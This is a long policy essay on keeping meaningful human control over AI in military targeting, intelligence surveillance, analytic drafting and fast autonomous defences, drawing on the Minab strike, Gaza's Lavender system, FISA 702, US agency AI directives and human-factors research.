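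Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. That may be correct under the contracts, but if the staff thought the software was checking for old records and the company thought the staff were, nobody was checking. Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag information that could disqualify a target, according to Zee News. Software could probably have helped to prevent the strike if anyone had asked for that function earlier.

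On the present evidence, the error began in the data, and the human checks that should have caught it failed. The software contributed mainly through what staff expected of it and how fast it let them work. It is not known whether Maven or Claude recommended the school. The building had been in the database for years, and a planner working from a printed list could have selected it.

Central Command had cut its civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one, although it later refilled a handful of posts, according to ProPublica's reporting as summarised by Straight Arrow News. People involved in the inquiry listed such cuts among the causes. Wes Bryant, formerly an adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody had checked whether the building was still a military target or whether civilians were inside. A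 larger team might have made those checks, but no published evidence shows that it would have reviewed this target.

The delay in publishing the report makes this harder to judge. An anonymous official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. But the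 Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could postpone that deadline by not declaring the report final.

### The September hearing in Washington

On September 16, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The hearing was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose notice lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

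The Minab strike supports the witnesses' main point, since somebody approved it. But the witness list included nobody from Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency or Palantir, who could have explained what the approver saw. The commission also added to its record a 2024 article about Israel's targeting software, which had raised the same question two years earlier.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

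In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommended buildings as targets. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

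If the 10 percent applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were there by mistake. Confirming that a target is male would have caught very few of those mistakes, because a male teacher whom the software mistook for a militant would pass the check. The error rate among approved targets would have stayed close to 10 percent. That figure also covers only mistaken identity, not the relatives and neighbours who die in a strike on someone the software identified correctly.

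The Israeli army confirmed that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said such systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and it called the article's figures baseless.

Both sides agree that the army used Lavender to help analysts identify people. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts, and The Cove treated them as disputed as late as 2026. To settle the matter, the army would have to release records of how long reviewers spent on each name, how many names they rejected and how many strikes later proved mistaken, or let an independent body examine those records.

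The Cove argues that the army needed a clear procedure for exercising human authority whether the check took 20 seconds or 200, whether the error rate was 10 percent or 1, and whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700. That is true, but the numbers still matter a great deal. With the lower error rate and the shorter list, 37 people would have been listed by mistake, a hundredth of the number that +972's figures imply.

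### Whether better identification outweighs more strikes

Supporters of targeting software say it can protect civilians by helping staff identify targets correctly. A program can compare a target's record with every image of the site taken since the record was made, which no analyst has time to do for thousands of buildings.

The available accuracy figures are less encouraging, though they are old. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures don't measure how well analysts do when they use it. They also cover only whether the software recognises an object, so labelling the Minab school as a two-storey building would have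 counted as a correct result.

The argument against using the software is that it can increase the number of strikes so much that more civilians die overall, even if each strike kills fewer on average. Suppose a force without the software carries out 200 strikes a day that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 100 in all. With the software, it carries out 1,000 strikes a day, and better identification cuts the average to 0.2, but the daily total doubles to 200. To keep the total at 100, the average would have to fall by four-fifths, to 0.1.

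Counting deaths per day can make the software look more harmful than it is. A thousand strikes in one day may replace strikes that would have followed over the next week, or destroy missiles before the enemy can fire them at a city. But Peter Layton, whose 2025 analysis for the British think tank RUSI is summarised by The Cove, argues that AI favours easier targets and whatever can be counted. If so, some of the extra strikes may hit buildings that were easy to find but hardly worth attacking.

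A commander can also choose how to use the time that software saves. CSET reports that the army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If a headquarters assigned 33 of the other 1,980 as reviewers, they could spend 15 minutes on each of a thousand targets a day. The effect on civilians depends partly on whether commanders use that time for checking targets or for more strikes, and reports from the first day in Iran suggest that they put more strikes ahead of checking.

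David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But keeping AI in a supporting role doesn't rule out harm, since at Minab, as far as anyone knows, the AI only supported the people who made the decision.

Better evidence would have to include:

- the number of recommendations, rejections, strikes and confirmed errors for each type of target, with the software and without it;
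- civilian deaths in a random sample of strikes, so that the count doesn't depend on which ones journalists reach;
- an estimate of how many strikes the force would have carried out without the software, and what the extra ones achieved;
- a trial of the kind described earlier, comparing staff with and without the software, on old target files that include some outdated entries.

The military probably already has much of the material for the first of these, but has not published it. The trial could be run in peacetime without putting anyone at risk. Until such results exist, there is no proof that these tools reduce or increase civilian harm overall. The volume argument still justifies caution about strikes on fixed targets, which can usually be delayed by a day.

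### Questions to answer before approving

The Cove proposes that a legal officer put five questions to the commander before any strike that AI has recommended. One asks whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and another asks where the data came from. A third asks whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard an ally has built into the software. Minab suggests some additions. An approver should be able to answer these questions:

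1. What is at this location today, and how old is the newest evidence for that?
2. What supports the identification apart from the record the software used?
3. Does any record behind the recommendation carry a warning, and who has resolved it?
4. Who is likely to be there at the planned time? The missiles hit Minab on a morning when children were at school.
5. Did the lawyer and the staff who checked the no-strike list examine any evidence themselves, or only the label in the file?
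6. What military advantage would the strike bring, and what would the force lose by waiting an hour or a day?
7. Until what moment can someone still stop the strike, and who would tell them to?

A reviewer with 20 seconds can't answer these questions herself, so her staff must put the answers in the file beforehand, with dates and names. If the first three answers are missing, she should refuse or delay the strike unless waiting would put lives at immediate risk.

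## Using AI to select people for surveillance and to write intelligence assessments

Intelligence agencies also use AI for work that may never lead to a strike. Software flags messages, travellers or other people, and an analyst decides what follows. Language models translate, summarise or draft the reports that go to officials and commanders. The main danger in selecting people is that false alarms can far outnumber correct flags, even when the software is very accurate. When a model drafts an assessment, readers may assume from the quality of the writing that someone has checked it, even if nobody has.

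### False alarms among a million people

Suppose an agency runs software over the records of 1 million people, 100 of whom are of real interest. The software correctly flags 99 percent of those 100 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That gives 99 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewing all of them takes about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 analysts.

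In general, let *p* be the share of people who are of real interest, *d* the share of them that the software detects, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is 0.0001. For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Detecting more of the right people would hardly help, because the software already finds nearly all of them.

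Real systems have the same problem. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the European Union's Court of Justice noted that manual checks had cleared at least five in six of the people whom automated processing flagged in 2018 and 2019. Agencies tend to publicise their successes. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security said that software had flagged an ordinary-looking car at a California border crossing for a "potentially suspicious pattern", and that agents had found 75 kilograms of drugs in it (The Star, *US Homeland Security Department reveals new AI guardrails*, 2023). Judging the software would also require knowing how many of the cars it flagged contained nothing illegal.

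An agency can reduce the work by raising the threshold, the score at which the software flags someone. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | People found | People missed | False flags | Hours of review (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 0 | 49,995 | 4,170 |
| As in the example | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 840 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Very high | 40 | 60 | 100 | 12 |

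Now suppose the agency cuts the team from 21 analysts to 10, which leaves 400 hours. If it keeps the old threshold and analysts rush to open every flag, each flag gets less than two and a half minutes. If they still take five minutes and open the flags in random order, they leave more than half unopened and miss about 52 of the 99 people the software found. With the high threshold, the agency misses 30 people, and analysts can spend more than 20 minutes on each flag. Raising the threshold is the best choice on these numbers, but managers may resist it because they would have to accept those 30 misses in advance.

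Careful review doesn't remove all errors. If an analyst recognises all 99 true cases but wrongly keeps 1 percent of the false ones, the agency puts 199 people under surveillance, and 100 of them are of no interest. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of an analyst's work, since one who rejected every flag unread would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every true case.

Agencies don't know these quantities as well as the example assumes. An agency can learn roughly how many flags are false by reviewing them, but nobody reviews the 989,902 people the software didn't flag, so the agency can't easily tell how many of them the software should have flagged. It can estimate this by adding known cases to the data and checking how many the software misses, much as a headquarters can plant errors to test its reviewers.

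### What American and British law require a person to decide

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the main American law on searching intercepted messages. It lets agencies compel US phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. A special court approves these procedures for up to a year, and agencies don't need a court order for each target.

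Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those foreigners. According to ARI, FBI staff must get approval and write down their justification before searching the data for an American, and the Justice Department must review the search within 180 days. Those rules apply to a person entering a name or an email address and don't specify what human review a machine's suggestion needs.

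Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection continues because the court's latest approval, from March, remains valid until March 17, 2027. The House voted in April to extend the law to 2029, but in June the Senate refused to take up the bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted the law renewed soon, before companies started refusing to comply.

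Some lawmakers want to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups object, because this would avoid a separate vote on whether searches for Americans need a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the question was still open on November 18.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A flag with a one percent chance of being right, as in the example above, couldn't support such an order by itself. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

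Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also allows bulk interception of messages sent or received abroad. A minister must sign the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. Analysts may select material for examination only for purposes listed in the warrant, and only when necessary and proportionate. To select the content of messages by someone known to be in Britain, they normally need a second warrant aimed at that person, with the same two approvals. An FBI agent can do the nearest American equivalent with internal approval. But Britain requires the second warrant only for content, so software can look for patterns in who contacted whom without one.

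Travellers have less protection. Section 702 allows searches to vet foreigners who want to enter the United States. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises a report by the staff of a federal privacy board. According to the post, the National Security Agency (NSA) generally passes on information about an American in these cases only if it is needed to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and probably contains significant foreign intelligence. The post suggests this limit may be too strict, since a border officer might need to know about a traveller's link to an American smuggler. But a looser rule would also make it easier for a false link to reach the officer.

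### Whether a machine reading a message counts as a search

Two disputes about ordinary software are the best guide to how American courts might answer this. In the first, agencies had built filters that let analysts run a broad search and then narrow the results to particular people. This let analysts reach an American's messages without the approvals and records required to search for that American. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites reports that the surveillance court ruled on March 17 that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department had already decided that each use of the FBI's filter should count as a search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, but it reportedly appealed the ruling.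 The government missed a September 13 legal deadline to publish the opinion or a summary, and had released neither by October 27.

The ruling makes the official statistics hard to interpret. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Official figures put the FBI's compliance with the search rules between 98.5 and 98.9 percent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, objects that unlogged filter searches were missing from both the count and the audits. This is a good objection to any compliance rate, because the rate can cover only the searches auditors know about.

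The second dispute is the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident convicted of trying to support a terrorist group. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching messages the government has already collected is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The government's lawful possession of the messages therefore did not settle whether it could search them. According to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*, a trial judge in the same case found in December 2024 that such searches without a warrant had violated the amendment.

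Neither dispute was about AI, but the surveillance court's reported reasoning suggests that an analyst who asks a language model for everything a certain American wrote about a protest is conducting a search of that person. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies when a model reads every message and ranks the writers by risk, because nobody has asked about anyone in particular.

One can reasonably argue that such scanning isn't a search. If a program reads a million messages and discards them, no person has learned anything. Agencies also need software to find Americans' messages so they can delete them, and requiring approval for that could leave Americans with less privacy. The opposing argument is that the software's output can harm someone as much as a search by name would. A message about sending money to a sick cousin abroad might put its writer on a list even though no analyst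 typed her name. If only searches by name counted as searches, an agency could also avoid the rules by asking vaguer questions.

The European Court of Human Rights took a broader view in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about an earlier British law. It held that bulk interception interferes with privacy at every stage, least at collection and more when computers apply search terms and when analysts read the results. The court therefore required safeguards throughout, including approval inside the agency before analysts use search terms linked to an identifiable person.

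A workable American rule might let software scan freely but treat each flag on an identifiable American as a search of that person, requiring the same approval and record. If all 10,098 flags in the example were on Americans, the agency would need more approvals than the number of searches the FBI recorded in all of 2025. It would then have a strong reason to raise its threshold for flagging people.

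The coalition of advocacy groups argues in its letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale. When analysts had to read every message, their limited time protected most people from surveillance, even where the law allowed it, and software removes much of that protection.

### The Department of Homeland Security's revised directive

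The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which screens travellers and has its own intelligence offices, revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, in September 2026. The January 2025 version required human oversight of AI that affected rights or safety, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the new version requires it only for "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects.

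Suppose software gives a traveller a high score, an officer questions her for three hours, and he then refuses her entry because of her answers. She would not have been questioned without the score, but the department could argue that her answers were the principal basis for the refusal. The rule would protect people whom software selects only if the department counted the decision to question them as a decision with serious effects.

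High-impact uses must have testing before deployment, assessments of the likely impact, adequate training and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop. It reports more than 50 such uses at DHS.

The directive still bans DHS from relying solely on AI output to arrest, search or penalise people, or to deny them benefits. The revision clarifies that translation and transcription don't count as relying on AI. This helps an office with thousands of hours of recordings, but a translation can be the only evidence against someone. The newspaper Haaretz reported that in 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original.

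The department's chief AI officer can now also waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI". The officer must consult the relevant officials and document the reasons, and can't waive a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. Many of the prohibited uses are illegal anyway, so the power to waive matters most where the directive goes further than the law. For example, CDO Magazine's list of the prohibited uses includes "unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring", and a waiver could apparently permit monitoring that is lawful but that the department had considered improper.

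### Analytic standards and fluent drafts

Messages selected under Section 702 shape what leaders believe. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief contained information from the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). Analysts who turn such material into assessments must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and substantially revised in 2015.

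The directive has nine standards for analytic work, three of which matter most here. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgments are, and consider alternative explanations. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires citations.

ICD 203 distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, likelihood and confidence, that people mix up in everyday speech. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and the directive gives each term for it a range, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely." Confidence depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might judge a missile test likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one source who has been wrong before.

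A language model has learned from a great deal of text written in the style of intelligence assessments and can imitate that style without doing the work an assessment requires.

| Standard | What a fluent draft can easily contain | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A citation after every claim | Whether the cited report supports the claim, and whether its source was in a position to know |
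| Uncertainty | "Likely" and "moderate confidence" in the usual places | Whether the evidence justifies those words |
| Facts kept apart from judgments | "We assess" before some of the sentences | Whether the other sentences really come from reporting |
| Alternatives | A paragraph on a second explanation | Whether anyone looked for evidence that would favour it |
| Change from earlier work | A statement that the judgment hasn't changed | Whether anyone compared it with the earlier assessment |

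The standard on alternative explanations is probably the hardest to check from the text alone. An editor can compare a cited source with the claim, but a paragraph on an alternative explanation looks the same whether an analyst spent a week on it or a model added it because assessments usually have one. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give too much weight to drafts that sound authoritative.

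Models can still help analysts meet some of the standards. They are good at making an argument clearer, and a program can quickly find every claim that lacks a citation. A model could also suggest explanations that a team no longer considers after following one country for ten years. The analyst would then have to test those explanations against the reporting, which takes longer than asking for them.

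Summaries create a separate problem because the analyst may never see what the model left out. If 199 reports describe a military exercise and one describes live ammunition arriving at night, a summary may accurately convey the 199 and leave out the one. An analyst could guard against this by asking for the reports that least fit the main account and reading them in full.

### The intelligence community's own AI rules

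The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, published six AI ethics principles in 2020. They say AI should be lawful, transparent and accountable, objective and equitable, centred on people, secure, and based on sound science. A longer framework, published with the principles, guides staff who buy, build or use AI. As MeriTalk noted, the principles don't modify or supersede laws, executive orders or policies, so in 2020 an analyst could ignore them without breaking a specific rule.

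That changed in January 2025 with ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that makes following the ethics guidance a minimum safeguard. It covers most AI that intelligence agencies use, including systems that only recommend or draft. Its main provisions on people are clearer than anything in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons:

- Staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
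- Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what the AI recommends, when appropriate.
- Recipients must learn, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent this.
- Where relevant, agencies must design AI so that staff can meet the analytic standards of ICD 203 and ICD 206.

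An analyst therefore has the authority to refuse a recommendation, which is one of the five conditions for real oversight. But the directive doesn't set a minimum amount of time for her to use it. An analyst who has 60 machine summaries to approve before noon may not have time to read most of them, even if she is free to reject any of them.

ICD 505 also tells agencies to adopt the restrictions and risk practices of National Security Memorandum 25, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. In July the Federation of American Scientists still listed ICD 505 in its index of directives, and no revision addressing the repeal appears to be public. The provisions on accountability and refusal don't depend on the old memorandum, so they should still apply. It is less clear whether agencies must continue the risk practices. Some duties come from a statute, so the president can't remove them by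 withdrawing a memorandum. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, requires a chief AI officer in each agency and standards for testing AI according to its risk.

### What the CIA, the NSA and the NGA say they do

The CIA has been the most open about using language models to write. In a speech on April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also described plans for AI "coworkers" to help analysts with basic tasks. According to Government Executive (2026), he said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgments and check drafts against tradecraft standards. He also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

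Key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, and often the only part a busy official reads. An analyst could write down her own conclusion before opening the AI's draft, as a reviewer of targets could. A model that checks tradecraft may confirm only that a draft has a paragraph on alternatives.

Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as "written without human involvement", while Government Executive reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports Ellis's assurance that people will continue to make the important decisions. That would be hard to reconcile with sending out a report no one had read, though the agency could consider a routine report unimportant.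 Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Each officer would then be responsible for far more text than one person can write, and perhaps more than one person can read.

The CIA accepts that this involves risk. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Speed does matter, since even a perfectly sourced warning is useless if it arrives after the attack. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that agencies could become obsolete without large changes to how they work. But to "course correct", the agency has to discover its errors, and a wrong assessment of a foreign leader's intentions may go unnoticed for years.

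The NSA appears to have published much less about its analysts' use of AI. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, lists it among the agencies changing to adopt AI quickly. Apart from the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos, the most specific public information is about the search filters that the surveillance court reportedly criticised. The American Prospect (2026) reports that both the FBI and the NSA used such tools.

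The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, sends out some products that no person has touched. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that it labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The label also shows which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the result. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

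The label is good practice, and few agencies seem to do as much. But it describes how the NGA made a product, not how likely the product is to be wrong. A general who reads that a machine identified a launcher can't tell whether such identifications are right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. The label would help the general more if it gave the measured error rate for that type of object in that terrain and weather. The NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's achievements models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting and classifying objects, but it doesn't specify on which images. Whitworth said that in targeting and in warning of attack, a person may need to double-check the model.

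### How uncertainty gets lost on the way to a decision

*AI and expertise*, by Martin (the pen name of an American counterintelligence analyst), describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which leaders rely on others to observe the world and make sense of it for them. When an analyst delegates part of this task to a model, the leader relies on an analyst who is in turn relying on the model's reading of the evidence. Each handover requires one side to put uncertainty into words and the other to interpret them.

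People conveyed probability badly long before AI. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording. ICD 203's numerical ranges partly respond to this problem, but they work only if the reader knows them and the writer has calculated a probability.

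Uncertainty can also be lost when reports are combined. Suppose that, according to an assessment, a country will attack if three things are all true, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A model that summarises three reports, each containing the word "likely", may well describe an attack as likely too. Under ICD 203 the right phrase would be "roughly even chance". An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy might act differently depending on which phrase the summary used.

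In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a study of AI in intelligence assessment for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CETaS concluded that AI can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work and make it harder for analysts to judge and communicate the limits of what they report. It recommended standard terms for uncertainty that comes from AI, and training for the officials who read the reports as well as the analysts who write them.

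Standard terms would help only if later summaries kept them. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A warning about AI can still be lost when an analyst paraphrases a machine-made product, a colleague cites the paraphrase, and a briefer condenses both into one spoken sentence. An editor could require that every key judgment, even in a shortened report, include its probability, its weakest source and any machine-made step that nobody has checked.

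## Keeping control when the system acts faster than a person can

An officer can delay a strike on a warehouse while her staff check the file, but she may have only 30 seconds to stop a missile from hitting her ship. With so little time, requiring a person to approve each action would make the system useless. People can still control it by deciding beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long. This control depends on how well they foresee the situation, because they may have no chance to correct the system once it acts.

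### Three tasks that outrun approval

A low-flying missile can reach a ship within half a minute of appearing on its radar, and an attacker can send several at once.

An operator cannot approve a strike by a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because the drone's request never arrives. Designers have to decide in advance whether the drone then aborts, continues to a target the operator has already marked, or searches for one itself. Aborting is safest for bystanders, but it lets an enemy stop any such drone by jamming it.

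Cyberattacks can spread faster than staff can discuss them. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If an administrator had taken one minute to approve a countermeasure, the number would have grown more than a hundredfold in that time. Defensive software can disconnect a suspicious computer at once, and a person can reconnect it later if the software was wrong. But disconnecting a hospital or an air-defence radar could kill people, so administrators should list the machines that software may never disconnect without a person's approval. They should also approve any counterattack themselves, since attackers often work through other people's computers.

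### A ship's air defence in seconds

The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from radar until it is close. If the radar is *a* metres above the sea and the missile is *b* metres above it, the radar can detect the missile from roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres away. A radar at 20 metres therefore first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away.

The timeline below assumes the system needs 10 seconds to confirm what it has found, the ship must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away, and an interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach that distance. These are round numbers, not the specifications of a real ship.

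| Event | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | 0 s | 0 s |
| System confirms the threat | 10 s | 10 s |
| Last moment to launch an interceptor | 82 s | 24 s |
| Interceptor meets the missile | 87 s | 29 s |
| Missile would hit the ship | 93 s | 31 s |
| Time left for a person to decide | 72 s | 14 s |

An officer could approve the defence against one slower missile. If eight arrive together, she has 9 seconds for each, or less than 2 seconds if they are the faster kind. Using all the available time also leaves the ship no second shot if the first interceptor misses.

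Both methods were in use on February 25, 1991, when Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. An officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester saw a radar contact that could have been an American jet, correctly judged that it was a missile, and had it shot down. The psychologist Gary Klein, who later studied the decision, estimated that it took about 40 seconds. During the same attack, an automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the Missouri had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the battleship. If the Jarrett's crew had blocked the gun from firing in the Missouri's direction, it could not have hit the battleship, even if it had still identified the decoy as a target.

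### The limits a commander can set before activation

The settings in this table are invented, but they show how a captain could restrict an automatic air defence before switching it on.

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects below 100 metres that approach faster than 200 m/s | Attacks on airliners at cruising height and on helicopters | A friendly jet comes in low and fast |
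| Area | Within 25 kilometres, except towards friendly ships | Rounds that hit a neighbouring ship | A friendly aircraft strays into the permitted area |
| Duration | 20 minutes, after which a person must approve each shot | Attacks on returning aircraft after the raid is over | Any mistake within the 20 minutes |
| Number of engagements | Four, until the captain renews the permission | A long run of errors, or an empty magazine | The first four are mistakes, or a fifth missile is real |
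| Conditions for stopping | A friendly identification signal, faulty radar data, or a target that turns away | Shots based on bad data or at something no longer approaching | A friendly aircraft's transponder is broken |

Each limit also has a cost, because an enemy who learns that the system stops after four engagements will send five missiles.

The effect is easier to calculate for a weapon that searches an area. Suppose a drone hunts for armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres for six hours, and one civilian lorry per square kilometre passes each hour. If the software mistakes one lorry in 200 for a target, the expected number of wrong attacks is

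20 × 6 × 1 × (1/200) = 0.6

Cutting the mission to 10 square kilometres and one hour reduces this to 0.05, a twelfth as many. But if snow makes the software mistake one lorry in ten, the expected number rises to 12 for the long mission and 1 for the short one. A limit of two engagements would still hold the drone to at most two wrong attacks. Limits on area and duration give the software fewer chances to make a mistake, while a limit on engagements caps the damage even if the software is far worse than its testers believed.

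None of these limits helps much if the commander chooses them badly. She needs to know who uses the road and when, and that knowledge can go out of date within hours, for example if a market opens in a field that was empty at dawn.

A military can also require an operator's consent before a weapon acts, even if the weapon could act without it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target. If that requirement is only a setting or a procedure, a commander under pressure can remove it, so the rules should specify who may do so.

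### What a watching operator can do

Once the defence is running, a person on the loop is useful mainly for information the system lacks. If she hears that a damaged friendly helicopter is returning without its identification signal, she can stop the system from firing into that part of the sky before the helicopter appears. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for displays that show "which actions the system will perform" and which the operator must perform. Without such a display, the operator might wait for the system to act on a contact while the system waits for her.

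She is much less useful for stopping the system in an emergency, partly because people are bad at watching screens on which little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

The best measurements of how long people need to recover come from research on automated cars:

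- Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds.
- Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their picture of where the cars were stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.
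- Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers who resumed control needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

A naval officer has more training than these drivers, and a warning of attack would make her more alert. But her task is harder, because she has to work out from symbols on a screen what is happening many kilometres away. If she needs even 10 seconds to understand the scene, she has 4 of her 14 seconds left to decide about the faster missile.

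Stopping the system takes time as well. Some guns of the Jarrett's type fire 75 rounds a second, so a two-second delay in pressing the button means 150 more rounds. The US Army's Patriot accidents in 2003 show that a crew may also accept the system's mistake and not try to stop the system.

A captain can make timely intervention more likely by changing watchkeepers before their attention fades and running surprise drills. She can also agree with the crew beforehand which events mean "stop", since recognising an agreed sign takes less time than judging a new situation. But if a drill shows that operators usually need 20 seconds to intervene and the system completes its attack in 15, the captain should treat the weapon as having nobody on the loop and set tighter limits.

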